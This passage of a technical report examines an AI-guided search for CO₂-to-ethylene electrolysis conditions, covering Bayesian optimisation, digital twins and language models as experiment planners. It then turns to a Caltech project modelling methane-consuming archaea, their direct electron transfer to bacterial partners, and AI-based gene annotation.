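| Expected improvement | 2.2 points | 3.8 points |

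The algorithm tests B because B could plausibly reach 60% or more, although it will probably do worse than the current best. A is likely to improve on the current best only slightly. If B gives only 41%, the test is still useful, because the model lowers its predictions for similar conditions and reduces their uncertainty. A may then have the highest score.

The choice depends heavily on the standard deviation. If B's were 10 points instead of 15, its expected improvement would be only 2.0, and the algorithm would test A. The model therefore has to estimate its uncertainty accurately, as well as predict the chemistry. This uncertainty is harder to estimate for some of the refinery's variables than for others. Voltages fall on a scale, so the model can easily calculate how close they are. But someone has to describe electrolytes such as potassium bicarbonate and caesium iodide in numbers,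 like the size of their ions, before the algorithm can compare them.

### Three goals at once

LILA's goals for the refinery include selectivity, durability and efficiency, which probably means energy efficiency. One way to handle several goals is to combine them into a single score. *Closed-loop, machine learning–driven optimization of reactor yields in reactive carbon electrolyzers* (2025) reports an automated search over six variables in a cell that makes CO. The score was the current that went into making CO, multiplied by the share of the CO₂ that the cell used. The best score, 44 mA/cm², came from a CO current of 54 mA/cm² and 81% use of the CO₂. Other conditions had reached a CO current of 87 mA/cm² or 100% use of the CO₂, so an algorithm that maximized only one of the two would have missed the best combination.

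To use a single score, the team must decide in advance how much each goal is worth. It can instead look for the whole set of best trade-offs, which MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022) call the Pareto front in *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*. A result is on the front if no other result is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

To extend expected improvement to this case, the algorithm measures how much a new result would push the front outwards. Suppose one tested condition gives 70% selectivity and 20% energy efficiency, and another gives 50% and 35%. On a graph with one goal on each axis, each result and the zero point are opposite corners of a rectangle. A new result of 72% and 22% would add 84 units to the total area the two rectangles cover. A compromise of 60% and 30% would add 100, so it scores higher, even though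 the first candidate beats an existing result on both goals. With a third goal, the area becomes a volume. Since the predictions are uncertain, the algorithm averages the gain over the possible results.

The autoGDE's tests are too short to measure durability, so this scheme doesn't easily account for it. The team could look for early signs of failure, such as a slow rise in hydrogen, but that would work only if those signs predict how long an electrode lasts.

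Another option is to estimate durability before testing, as a 2026 study of ruthenium oxide catalysts did. These catalysts release oxygen from water, and the more active ones usually break down sooner. According to the Trienens Institute, the researchers combined theory with measurements to estimate how active and stable each material would be and whether it could be made. In 379 experiments, they found seven oxides that were both more active and more durable than the previous leading catalysts. This is encouraging for the refinery, although copper under an organic film fails differently from an oxide.

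### What the digital twins add

Adam Weber of Berkeley Lab will build the digital twins, which are computer models updated with measurements from the real cells. Ertugrul and colleagues cite his earlier work, including a 2018 model of gas diffusion electrodes for CO₂, a 2019 model of membrane-electrode assemblies and a 2024 study of how CO₂ crosses the membrane in such an assembly.

A model of this kind has equations for transport, which describe how gas, liquid and ions move through the electrode, and equations for the reactions at the catalyst. A widely used reaction equation, the Tafel equation, gives the size of the current that goes into a product:

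current = i\* × θ × (c / c₀) × exp(−αFη / RT)

Here c is the amount of CO₂ at the catalyst, measured against a reference amount c₀, and θ is the share of the surface available to that reaction. The overpotential η is the voltage beyond the minimum that the reaction needs, and it is negative at a cathode. F, R and T are the Faraday constant, the gas constant and the temperature. The constants i\* and α depend on the catalyst. If α is 0.5, every extra 0.12 volts multiplies the current by about ten at room temperature, as long as enough CO₂ arrives.

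Such equations rule out some predictions that a purely statistical model might make. For example, if a cell receives one millilitre of CO₂ a minute, no catalyst can use more than about 0.39 amperes to make ethylene, because each CO₂ molecule takes up only six electrons in the reaction. If three-quarters of the gas turns into carbonate instead, the limit falls to about 0.1 amperes. A Gaussian process fitted to tests at low current does not include this limit and could predict a result well above it.

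Far from any data, an ordinary Gaussian process usually predicts a constant, such as the average of past results. Researchers can combine the two kinds of model by replacing that constant with a physics model's prediction, so that the Gaussian process only has to learn the physics model's errors.

*A physics-based data-driven model for CO2 gas diffusion electrodes* (Grega, Therrien and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with data from AdaCarbon, a system of seven robots that makes and tests electrodes. The robots had made three copies of each of 30 electrode designs, which differed in their amounts of copper, silver and two ion-conducting polymers. Adding the physics cut the average error in predicting faradaic efficiency from 4.8 percentage points to 2.5.

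The researchers then simulated a search for the design that made the most ethylene. The algorithm started with results for three designs and chose among the other 27, which the robots had already tested. Picking at random would take 13 steps on average to find the best one. The published speed-ups work out to about 4.5 steps for the ordinary Gaussian process and about 4.2 for the version with physics. Halving the prediction error shortened the search by only a fraction of an experiment, less than a third. There was little room for improvement with only 27 candidates, and physics could help more in a space of billions. But the study is much better evidence that physics improves predictions than that it speeds up a search.

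Weber cannot take the reaction constants from a handbook, because published values vary by orders of magnitude and a 1% change in α for ethylene changed the predicted ethylene efficiency by 9.4%. Grega and colleagues therefore fitted the constants to the robots' data. Weber will probably have to do the same with data from the autoGDE.

A wrong twin could do harm by making the algorithm's uncertainty estimates too low. In the worked example, a twin that cut candidate B's standard deviation from 15 points to 10 would make the algorithm test A instead of B. That is the better choice if the twin is right. But if the twin leaves out something that matters, such as how the organic coating changes the water at the surface, the algorithm could never test the best region of the search.

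Researchers can also search for good designs with a physics model alone. *Optimized tandem catalyst patterning for CO2 reduction flow reactors* (2025) uses one to choose the lengths of silver and copper sections along a reactor, so that CO made on the silver can react further on the copper. The refinery team could similarly use its digital twins to rule out poor conditions before testing them on the instrument.

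### LILA's part

LILA Sciences, a start-up, raised $200 million in seed funding to build automated laboratories and the AI that runs them, Latitude Media reported. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes the company's system as a set of AI agents, driven by a central reasoning model, that propose hypotheses, screen candidates by computer, run experiments in the company's own laboratories and analyse the results. The article credits the system with discoveries including better catalysts for making hydrogen. In the refinery project, LILA's AI will instead have to work with a university's instrument and with data that the company did not collect.

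Gregoire is on leave from Caltech and is LILA's chief autonomous science officer. He has described the search for an oxygen-releasing catalyst that doesn't use iridium, a very scarce metal, as a good example of a problem for LILA. The refinery's cells also release oxygen at the anode, but the project's announced work is on the cathode.

If LILA uses a reasoning model for the refinery, that model may work differently from Bayesian optimisation. A language model can draw on published chemistry before the first experiment, whereas a Gaussian process with no data can do little more than guess. The evidence on how well language models choose experiments is mixed:

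- Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave open-source language models the task of choosing experiments in genetics and molecular chemistry. When the researchers replaced the true results with shuffled ones, the models did no worse, so they were not learning from the experiments. Gaussian processes consistently did better.
- *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* reports that a language model combined with Bayesian optimisation beat Bayesian optimisation alone, mostly early in the search. One of its two test problems had ten variables and concerned making hydrogen with light.
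- Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, kept the usual scoring step but had a language model supply the predictions and their uncertainties.
- Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, a July 2026 preprint from the University of Liverpool, give their verdict in the title.

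The models in the first two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger, so they may no longer fail to learn from results. The safest design still looks like a combination of a reasoning model to suggest where to start and a statistical model to track the results. The shuffling test would be an easy check on LILA's agent, because the team could run it on existing autoGDE data.

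LILA has a similar but broader task in Northwestern's polyethylene project, which Sargent leads. An electrical stage makes the ethylene, and a heat-driven stage turns it into polyethylene. LILA's "reasoning-and-planning AI" will treat the two stages as one system, because a good choice for one can be bad for the other. For example, traces of CO in the ethylene can poison the catalysts that make polyethylene.

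Northwestern University describes the AI as "helping researchers identify combinations" of catalysts and conditions, a description that doesn't specify who or what will run the tests. In the Caltech project, the algorithm itself is supposed to operate the instrument. Both projects make ethylene from CO₂, so data from one could be useful to the other, but neither team has announced plans to share any.

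### Earlier loops in electrochemistry

The study by Kim and colleagues at the University of British Columbia shows that a search can need few experiments. Their equipment absorbs CO₂ from simulated exhaust gas into a liquid, then pumps the liquid through a cell that turns the CO₂ into CO on a silver catalyst. "Closed-loop" in the title refers to this circulating liquid. The four variables were the liquid's temperature and flow rate, the gas flow rate and the current density.

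The researchers began with eight experiments spread across the possible settings. A Bayesian algorithm then chose 21 more, using the method described above for balancing several goals. The share of CO₂ captured reached 83%, compared with 30% in the group's earlier work, and the faradaic efficiency for CO rose from 30% to 42%. The cell then ran for 80 hours with no noticeable decline.

These gains are large, but nobody ran a second search by another method, so it's unclear how much of them is due to the algorithm. The best settings combined a slow flow of gas with a fast flow of liquid. Slow gas has more time to dissolve, so an experienced engineer might have tried this early. One of the 21 experiments gave much worse results than two others with similar settings. Real equipment varies like this, which is why the researchers set the algorithm to allow for 15% uncertainty in every measurement.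 The refinery's algorithm will need a similar allowance, especially if people continue to coat the electrodes by hand.

In 2025, Sargent's group searched for catalysts that turn CO₂ into propylene, a three-carbon molecule. A robotic platform made and tested 300 compositions drawn from 15 elements. After each round, a machine-learning model proposed the next candidates, and the researchers adjusted how much weight it gave to different chemical properties. The group found the best catalyst, copper with 2% indium, after five rounds.

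The group estimated that this was about 165 times faster than a conventional search, with a 33-fold gain from laboratory automation and a further fivefold gain from human guidance. The estimate includes no separate figure for the machine-learning model. Based on this breakdown, the refinery team might gain more from a robot that coats electrodes than from a better algorithm.

The largest of these searches used CRESt, a robotic system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT News reported in 2025 that the system explored more than 900 chemical compositions in 3,500 electrochemical tests. It drew on published research and scientists' comments as well as its own results, and it used cameras to spot problems and suggest corrections. According to JoVE's summary of the paper in *Nature*, the work took three months, which works out to almost 40 tests a day. The search produced an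 eight-element catalyst for fuel cells that run on formate, with 9.3 times the performance of existing catalysts for the same cost. If the autoGDE reached its estimated 100 tests a day, it could run 3,500 tests in five weeks, but CRESt also made the catalysts it tested.

*Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) outlines a broader loop for CO₂ catalysts, in which AI designs the materials, machines make them, and instruments examine each catalyst before and after its test. Examining the catalysts after testing would be useful to the refinery because copper changes shape during the reaction. An algorithm given data on only the starting material may attribute the results to a surface that has since changed.

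### From carbon dioxide to nitrogen and sulfur

The hardest step in the plan is applying what the algorithm has learned from CO₂ to raw materials that contain nitrogen or sulfur. LILA says success with the refinery would provide a "generalizable blueprint" for discovering other catalysts. The equipment and search method seem more likely to transfer to that work than the chemical knowledge does.

The pumps, the control software and the scoring rule would work much as before. Parts of the digital twin would too, since the equations for how gas moves through pores apply to any gas. The reaction constants would not carry over, because each is specific to a reaction and a surface. The predictions are very sensitive to these constants, even for CO₂.

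Nitrate, a common pollutant in wastewater, shows how much can change. A cathode can turn it into ammonia:

NO₃⁻ + 6 H₂O + 8 e⁻ → NH₃ + 9 OH⁻

Nitrate reaches the electrode dissolved in the electrolyte, whereas CO₂ enters through the back of the electrode as a gas. With nitrate, a gas diffusion electrode therefore loses its main advantage, and the speed at which nitrate moves through the liquid limits the current. Much of the ammonia also stays in the liquid, where the 2024 instrument's mass spectrometer would not detect it. The team would need a new way to measure the ammonia before the AI could use each result to choose the next experiment.

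Sulfur poses a different problem because it binds strongly to many metals, including copper, and can block the sites where reactions happen. Kim and colleagues mention sulfur oxides as an impurity that gas-fed CO₂ cells handle worse than liquid-fed ones. The next project's raw material would be a compound that spoils the CO₂ catalyst, so a coating that works well for CO₂ might be useless there.

An existing loop for nitrate collects its own data instead of relying on results from CO₂. *Autoammonia* (Pinilla-Sánchez, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving laboratory shared between the University of Toronto and ICFO, a research institute near Barcelona. The laboratory makes catalysts of varying composition and tests them in electrolytes that imitate wastewater, and a Bayesian algorithm proposes new catalysts for each electrolyte. The conference abstract gives no performance figures,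 so it shows that researchers can build such a loop for nitrogen chemistry but not how well it works.

One way to reuse old data carefully is domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained on one kind of data so that it works on another. Ding (2025), in *Leveraging data mining, active learning, and domain adaptation*, applied it to oxygen-releasing catalysts. Moving from CO₂ to nitrate is a bigger jump than moving between catalysts for the same reaction, and it could make the algorithm overconfident. If the algorithm treats thousands of CO₂ tests as evidence about nitrate, its standard deviations will be too small and it will avoid conditions that it should explore.

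For a new raw material, the team would do better to keep the transport equations, refit the reaction constants and start with a small set of widely spread tests, as Kim and colleagues did with their first eight.

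## The microbial project: its aim, organisms and partners

Victoria Orphan's project aims to predict what communities of microbes do in their natural surroundings, including how they feed, how long they live and what they release. According to Caltech, the team will use AI tools to help develop dynamic models of how microbes interact. Neither Caltech nor the Department of Energy has listed the organisms or datasets the team will use, but the announcement describes only one system, which Orphan's laboratory has studied for decades. In this system, anaerobic methanotrophic archaea (ANME), single-celled organisms that consume methane where there is no oxygen, pass electrons to bacteria.

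### The title, term by term

The project's official title is "AI-Driven Prediction of Emerging Microbial Phenotypes in Electrogenic Consortia Across Scales". An "emerging" phenotype ("emergent" in the department's wording) is a trait or behaviour that appears only when the parts act together. One example is consuming methane with sulfate, which neither partner normally does alone.

The team has not publicly defined "across scales", but the phrase probably covers everything from proteins a few nanometres wide, through cells about a micrometre long, to consortia tens or hundreds of micrometres across and the sediment around them. As for "AI-driven", Caltech describes only one AI tool, which assigns likely functions to genes, a task called gene annotation.

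### What the department asked for

The DOE Office of Science said in its call for applications, under the topic "Scaling the Biotechnology Revolution", that the complexity of living systems and long, costly development cycles hold biotechnology back. Within that topic, it asked teams in the project's focus area, "Genotype to Phenotype" (from genes to traits), to "predict emergent phenotypic outcomes within microbes and plants" from genomic, biomolecular, metabolic and environmental factors. Teams were to combine environmental data with "multi-omics", large-scale measurements of genes, RNA, proteins and other molecules. The department also wanted AI that needs much less training data and whose predictions in the field depend less on context.

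The project is one of four that the DOE Office of Science lists as selected in this area. The others concern interactions within microbiomes, sorghum plants that resist falling over, and AI models for redesigning metabolism.

Orphan's project fits the department's scientific problem much better than its stated purpose of producing more fuels, chemicals and materials at home, since ANME consume a fuel and leave bicarbonate and sulfide. It especially suits the request for AI that can work with little data, because these microbes grow so slowly that data are hard to collect. Caltech applied under "Genotype to Phenotype" rather than a neighbouring focus area on engineering microbial communities, which suggests that the team wants to predict what these communities do before anyone tries to redesign them.

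### Why a list of genes is not enough

Biologists usually learn what a gene does by growing an organism, disabling the gene and seeing what changes. They couldn't do this with ANME, which nobody had grown in pure culture by 2022. That year, in *Comparative genomics reveals electron transfer and syntrophic mechanisms differentiating methanotrophic and methanogenic archaea*, Chadwick, Skennerton and colleagues, including Orphan, pieced together 28 ANME genomes from environmental samples and compared them with 11 earlier ones. The new genomes were between 46% and 98% complete, so a gene missing from one of them may be absent from the organism or may lie in DNA the researchers didn't recover.

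Even a complete list can mislead, because ANME break down methane with largely the same enzymes that their relatives, the methanogens, use to make it. ANME run the reactions in reverse, so the pathway alone does not show whether an organism produces or consumes methane. A better clue is that ANME have five to eight times as many genes for multihaem cytochromes as methanogens do. These proteins hold several haems, iron-containing groups that can each take up an electron and pass it on.

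Other genes have no settled function. Many ANME carry genes that resemble those for formate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that acts on formate. These genes are fairly active, but Chadwick and colleagues could not tell which molecule the ANME enzymes act on.

The clearest evidence that neighbours affect what a microbe does comes from HotSeep-1, a bacterium that lives with ANME in hot seabed sediment. Wegener, Krukenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Intercellular wiring enables electron transfer between methanotrophic archaea and bacteria*, separated it from its partner by supplying hydrogen as food. Growing alone on hydrogen, HotSeep-1 doubled every 4 to 6 days and had a smooth surface. The consortium with ANME took about 68 days to double, and a dense network of thin filaments joined the two kinds of cell. The bacterium's genome was more than 99% identical in the two cultures. A list of its genes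 would show that HotSeep-1 can make filaments and use hydrogen, but not which it is doing in a given patch of sediment.

### How two organisms live on one reaction

ANME are several lineages of archaea that share a way of life. In the sea they live with sulfate-reducing bacteria, which use sulfate much as animals use oxygen. The partnership works in four steps:

1. An ANME cell takes in methane and removes its electrons in stages, turning the carbon into bicarbonate.
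2. Carriers in the cell's membrane collect the electrons, eight for each methane molecule.
3. The electrons leave the ANME cell and reach a bacterium.
4. The bacterium uses them to turn sulfate into sulfide.

The two halves of the reaction are:

CH₄ + 3 H₂O → HCO₃⁻ + 9 H⁺ + 8 e⁻ (in the ANME)

SO₄²⁻ + 9 H⁺ + 8 e⁻ → HS⁻ + 4 H₂O (in the bacterium)

Together they give:

CH₄ + SO₄²⁻ → HCO₃⁻ + HS⁻ + H₂O

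Wegener and colleagues note that in nature this releases only 20 to 40 kilojoules per mole of methane. Burning methane in oxygen releases about 800. Spread over eight electrons, the 20 to 40 kilojoules correspond to a driving voltage of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 volts, compared with 1.5 for a household battery.

In the hot culture, the reaction yielded 34 kilojoules per mole of methane, which the two partners must share. An equal split would give each 17 kilojoules. Cells store energy by making a molecule called ATP, which typically takes at least 50 kilojoules per mole. By this rough calculation, each partner needs its share of the energy from about three methane molecules to make one ATP. Cells can accumulate such small amounts of energy by pumping ions across a membrane and then letting them flow back through the enzyme that makes ATP.

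Little is left for growth. Besides the 68 days for the hot culture, which grew at 60 °C, researchers have measured these doubling times:

- about 102 days for consortia at 7 °C, taken from 600 metres down at Hydrate Ridge, off Oregon, in McGlynn, Chadwick and colleagues, *Supporting Information for "Single cell activity reveals direct electron transfer in methanotrophic consortia"*
- one to seven months for three cultures kept at between 10 and 50 °C, in Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Redox conduction facilitates direct interspecies electron transport in anaerobic methanotrophic consortia*

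A consortium with a doubling time of 102 days would double fewer than three times during a nine-month Phase I award. The team will therefore probably have to rely on existing cultures and data, or on measurements that require little growth.

### Evidence that electrons pass directly

In many microbial partnerships, one organism releases a molecule, such as hydrogen or formate, that diffuses to the other, which consumes it. Researchers long expected ANME to work the same way, but their tiny energy yield makes this difficult. The molecule must be concentrated enough around the ANME to diffuse to the bacteria, yet dilute enough for the ANME to keep gaining energy by making it. *Controls on Interspecies Electron Transport and Size Limitation of Anaerobically Methane-Oxidizing Microbial Consortia* (He, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) describes the likely result, in which the product builds up and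 metabolism shuts down.

In 2015, McGlynn and colleagues, a team led by Orphan, tested three explanations that predict different patterns of activity within a consortium:

| Proposed link | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| A diffusing molecule | Activity depends strongly on the consortium's size and on how the cells are arranged. |
| Sulfur, made by ANME that reduce sulfate themselves | ANME activity is unrelated to that of the bacteria, but bacteria near ANME are more active. |
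| Direct electron transfer | The partners' activities rise and fall together, and arrangement matters less. |

The researchers added ammonium containing a heavy form of nitrogen to sediment from Hydrate Ridge. Active cells build this nitrogen into their proteins. After 20 days they cut the consortia into slices one micrometre thick. Fluorescent probes showed which cells were archaea and which were bacteria, and an ion beam measured the heavy nitrogen in each cell. The study covered 62 consortia and more than 5,000 cells.

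Distance from a partner made little difference. McGlynn and colleagues compared cells with and without a partner in their immediate neighbourhood, separately for the archaea and bacteria of each consortium. Only five of the 95 comparisons with enough cells for a statistical test showed a significant difference. This is strong evidence against the steep gradients that a slowly diffusing molecule would create.

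The study does not quite show that distance is irrelevant, and being close to a partner may help a little. In all five significant cases, cells next to a partner were more active, by about 10% to 75%. Among ANME in the larger of the study's two groups of consortia, cells near a bacterium were more active on average in 23 of 29 testable cases, though usually by less than 20%. The slices were also two-dimensional, so a cell that seemed isolated could have had a partner just above or below it.

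Wegener and colleagues tested whether hydrogen carried the electrons in their hot culture. They blocked the bacteria from consuming hydrogen and measured how fast it accumulated. If hydrogen carried all the electrons, the culture should have made about 420 nanomoles per litre per minute, but it made only 2 or 3. The traces present could have given HotSeep-1 enough energy per molecule to live on, but the culture produced hydrogen too slowly for it to be the main carrier.

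When the researchers added hydrogen, the bacteria consumed it and methane oxidation fell, then recovered once the hydrogen was gone. This would be expected if the ANME depend on the bacteria to take their electrons and the hydrogen gave the bacteria a better supply. None of the other possible electron carriers the group supplied led to significant sulfide production on its own.

In 2016, Orphan's group removed the need for the bacteria. The researchers took sediment from the Santa Monica Basin, off California, removed the sulfate and added AQDS, a dissolved compound that accepts electrons. Each AQDS molecule takes two electrons, so consuming one methane molecule should use up four of them. The group supplied 50 micromoles of AQDS, and the microbes consumed about 12.5 micromoles of methane before stopping, as predicted. For the first six days, they consumed methane as fast as they did with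 sulfate.

Labelled nitrogen showed that the ANME kept growing while their bacterial partners did not. The ANME doubled in about 3.3 months with AQDS, compared with 2.9 months with sulfate. The experiment shows that ANME can pass electrons to something other than a living partner. But because AQDS is dissolved, the experiment doesn't show how the electrons reach the bacteria in nature.

Genomes provide separate evidence. Chadwick and colleagues found that most ANME lack the enzymes to make hydrogen, and that none of the 39 marine genomes has the usual genes for making acetate while gaining energy or for carrying formate across the membrane. Gaps in the genomes matter less here because the same genes were missing from many samples taken in different places. An earlier review, *Reverse Methanogenesis and Respiration in Methanotrophic Archaea* (2017), reported experiments that ruled out methanol,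 hydrogen, methanethiol, acetate and carbon monoxide.

The sulfur proposal lasted longer because it came from experiments on an ANME-2 culture. But when Wegener and colleagues gave the hot culture elemental sulfur, it did not respond as predicted. *Genomic Insights into Niche Partitioning across Sediment Depth among Anaerobic Methane-Oxidizing Archaea in Global Methane Seeps* (2023) reports that only 4 of 47 ANME genomes contained a gene for the first step of using sulfate. Nearly half of the ANME-2 genomes had a gene for using sulfite, a related compound, so some sulfur chemistry in ANME remains possible, but it is unlikely to be the general explanation.

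Orphan co-wrote most of these studies, including the 2015 and 2016 experiments and the genome comparison. The hot-culture study came from a separate group in Germany that used a different ANME lineage and a different method, so its agreement with the other studies is particularly strong evidence.

### What carries the electrons

Caltech says the electrons pass through a "conductive matrix" between the cells. In 2025, Yu and colleagues, including Orphan and Wegener, made the first direct measurements of these consortia's electrical properties. They used three cultures that had become free of sediment after years of cultivation, since sediment would have interfered with the measurements. They dried small samples onto a chip carrying pairs of electrodes 5 micrometres apart and measured the conductance, which is how readily current flows. For comparison, they used *Geobacter*, a bacterium well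 known for passing electrons outside its cells.

| Sample | Mean conductance (microsiemens) |
|---|---|
| *Geobacter* film grown on an electrode | 600 |
| ANME-1 with HotSeep-1 | 32 |
| ANME-2a with its bacteria | 14 |
| ANME-2a and ANME-2c with their bacteria | 2 |
| *Geobacter* cells grown loose in liquid | 0.042 |

The *Geobacter* film conducted about 19 to 300 times better than the consortia, so Yu and colleagues are generous in calling the consortia's conductance "close to" the film's. The consortia conducted about 50 to 760 times better than the loose *Geobacter* cells. These comparisons are rough because the researchers did not correct for sample thickness and had only two samples of the ANME-2a culture.

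Heat or oxygen destroyed the conductance within a day. Both damage proteins but should leave carbon and minerals intact. The conductance did not change after a chemical treatment that locks proteins in place while loose molecules wash away. Proteins are therefore the most likely conductor.

A second test used live, undried consortia. The researchers held one electrode at a fixed voltage, slowly changed the voltage of the other, and looked for current crossing the gap. The current peaked at a particular voltage, rather than rising steadily as it would in an ordinary wire. This is expected if electrons hop between sites that must be empty to receive an electron and full to pass one on, as haems in cytochromes do. The current crossed 5 micrometres, several times the length of a cell, so the material could link an ANME cell to a bacterium it isn't touching.

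This is the best evidence so far that the consortia can conduct electrons, but it does not identify the protein responsible. The researchers could not remove a cytochrome gene to see whether conduction stopped. ANME made up only 25% to 57% of each culture, although the team detected no bacteria known to conduct electrons.

Other candidates remain. Wegener and colleagues thought that the filaments on HotSeep-1, about 10 nanometres thick, were pili, hair-like structures made of a protein called pilin. They compared HotSeep-1 with *Geobacter*, whose conductive filaments researchers then attributed partly to pili. Later work weakened the comparison by showing that one kind of conductive *Geobacter* filament is made of cytochromes. Some researchers have proposed a form of carbon that ANME produce, but this carbon should have survived heating. Others have found a small electron-carrying molecule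 in ANME-1 cultures, and Yu and colleagues could not fully rule out that it contributes.

One problem with the cytochromes is voltage. Electrons tend to move towards higher potentials, but they would have to move to a lower one to reach the bacterium's half of the reaction. The conducting material's midpoint, the potential at which half of its sites hold an electron, lay between 24 and 94 millivolts, while the potential for turning sulfate into sulfide is about −220 millivolts. At −220 millivolts, a simple one-electron carrier would have more than 10,000 full sites for every empty one, so electrons would have almost nowhere to hop.

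Yu and colleagues suggest that large cytochromes avoid this limit because their many haems take up electrons over a wide range of potentials. The range can span several hundred millivolts in cytochromes from *Geobacter* and similar bacteria, but nobody has yet shown a wide range in the giant cytochromes of ANME, the largest of which has 86 haem-binding sites.

The other problem is how electrons leave the ANME cell. Many archaea have an outer protein coat, and in ANME-2 and ANME-3 some of the giant cytochromes contain a section that appears to fit into this coat. Chadwick and colleagues think these cytochromes carry electrons through it. Earlier researchers had doubted that the giant cytochromes mattered, because in one culture their genes were less active than those of smaller cytochromes. Chadwick and colleagues reply that a cell may need only a few channels through its coat but many small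 cytochromes to cover the distance beyond it.

ANME-1 do not fit this picture. They have fewer cytochromes, with at most 10 haem sites each, and none contains a recognisable section for the coat. Yet the ANME-1 culture had the highest conductance of the three. Differences in sample thickness may account for some of this, and HotSeep-1 has large cytochromes of its own. Still, a ranking of the consortia by the ANME's genes would probably have put ANME-1 last. A model that explained the result would be a good example of the genotype-to-phenotype prediction the department wants.

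### The team

| Person | Position | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria Orphan (lead) | Professor of environmental science and geobiology, Caltech | ANME and their partners, including measurements of single cells |
| Christopher Henry | Senior computational biologist, Argonne National Laboratory | Computer modelling in biology |
| Christof Meile | Professor, University of Georgia | Models of reactions and electron transport in ANME consortia |
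| Joshua Goldford | Scientist, Dayhoff Labs; former postdoctoral scholar at Caltech | Brings the company's AI pipeline for gene annotation |

Orphan has worked on these organisms from the start and was lead author of a 2001 study that identified archaea as methane consumers. The Department of Energy is also a long-standing supporter. Caltech's *Flowing Electrons Help Ocean Microbes Gulp Methane*, an account of the 2015 experiment, names the department as the funder. In that account, Orphan called the result one of the first examples of direct electron transfer between uncultured microbes in the environment, and expected such transfer to be more common than scientists realised.

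Meile has the closest scientific ties to Orphan of anyone on the team. The two co-wrote the 2021 study of electron transport and consortium size and a 2019 modelling study that used measured reaction rates and patterns of activity. The team therefore starts with models of the organisms it wants to predict. Henry adds modelling expertise from a national laboratory, and Goldford links the project to the company that supplies the annotation tool.

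### The uses Orphan hopes for

Orphan hopes that identifying the key features of electron transfer could help people develop new nanomaterials or build synthetic communities of microbes with similar electrical properties. She also mentions industrial processes, geoengineering and a better understanding of how microbes keep an environment healthy. The modelling approach might help other researchers combine different kinds of microbial data. Caltech does not present any of these possible long-term benefits as a result the team will deliver under this award.

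The experiments suggest that some of these applications are far off. A material that stops conducting within a day in air would need protection or redesign to be useful in most devices. An organism that takes months to double would be a poor choice for a factory, so engineers would probably want to identify the relevant genes and move them into a faster-growing microbe.

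## How AI and modelling are to predict what the microbes do

Caltech has named the people who will predict how the microbes behave and one of the tools they will use, but it has not published a method. The partners' earlier work suggests how they could combine their approaches.

Dayhoff Labs' AI pipeline would assign likely functions to the genes. Henry's methods would turn those functions into metabolic models, mathematical descriptions of the reactions an organism's genes allow. Meile's methods would add the organisms' spatial arrangement and calculate how chemicals and electrons move between them. This sequence is an inference, and the team may combine the parts differently.

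### From DNA to gene functions

Annotation starts with software that finds the genes in a stretch of DNA and translates each one into the amino acid sequence of its protein. The usual next step is to search a database of known proteins for similar sequences, often with a program named BLAST, and assign the new protein the function of its closest match. This works because proteins with a common ancestor often keep the same function.

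Related proteins don't always keep the same function. When a cell duplicates a gene, the spare copy can take on a new function while its sequence changes fairly little. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) discuss an example from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Its protein YciO has nearly the same active site as TsaC, an enzyme that helps modify one kind of RNA. YciO carries out TsaC's reaction about 20,000 times more slowly in a test tube, and it does not perform TsaC's function in living cells.

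Developers train a protein language model on millions of proteins by hiding some amino acids and having the model predict them from the rest. The model turns each protein into a long list of numbers that reflects patterns related to the protein's shape and function. Researchers then train a second, smaller program to predict a protein's function from those numbers, using proteins whose function they already know. This approach doesn't depend on lining up two sequences, and two proteins can have similar numbers even when BLAST finds no resemblance between them.

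Structure-based methods compare proteins' three-dimensional shapes, which usually change more slowly than their sequences as organisms evolve. AI programs such as AlphaFold predict a protein's shape, and search tools such as Foldseek find known proteins with a similar fold. *Baktfold* presents software that uses structural information to annotate microbial proteins, many of which standard programs label only "hypothetical". This could help with ANME, the methane-consuming archaea, because many of their genes have no established function. But proteins with similar shapes, like those with similar sequences, can have different functions, as in the case of YciO.

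There is no public information on which of these methods Dayhoff Labs uses. Caltech says only that the pipeline should improve the annotations in the team's datasets and make them more useful "in the full context of the environments" where the microbes live. The pipeline might use information about the environment, or the phrase might just describe what the better annotations are for. An unofficial copy of what appears to be Dayhoff Labs' home page mentions an interest in networks of enzymes and in early life, but no annotation tool. Because the pipeline has no public technical description or accuracy figures, tests of other tools are the best guide to what it could achieve.

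A general-purpose language model would be a poor substitute for a specialised tool in classifying enzymes. Biologists give each enzyme a four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) number. The first part identifies one of seven broad classes, and the full number identifies one of 4,963 specific entries. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) reports that general-purpose models picked the right broad class 28% to 54% of the time but almost never gave the right full number. BLAST, Foldseek and specialised models also did worse at the finer levels, but remained usable.

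### How often the annotations are right

Annotation works well for proteins with known relatives. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares prediction methods on 974 microbial enzymes. Each method had to choose the first three parts of the enzyme's EC number from 161 possibilities. BLAST was right for 80.5% of the enzymes. Simple classifiers using features from a protein language model were right for 78.9% to 85.6%, depending on the version of the features.

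BLAST found no match for 12.6% of the enzymes. If those were counted as failures, it was right about 92% of the time when it did find a match. For the unmatched enzymes, the language-model features put the right answer among the top five guesses 62% of the time. A shortlist of five is useful for an obscure microbe because a biologist can test five possibilities.

In a harder test, Hu and colleagues removed a whole group of related enzymes from the training data and used the classifier to predict only the broad class of each missing enzyme. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It did best on enzymes that split molecules with water (68%) and worst on those that rearrange a molecule's atoms (23%). A language model can therefore suggest what kind of chemistry an unfamiliar enzyme performs, but a metabolic model needs the specific reaction.

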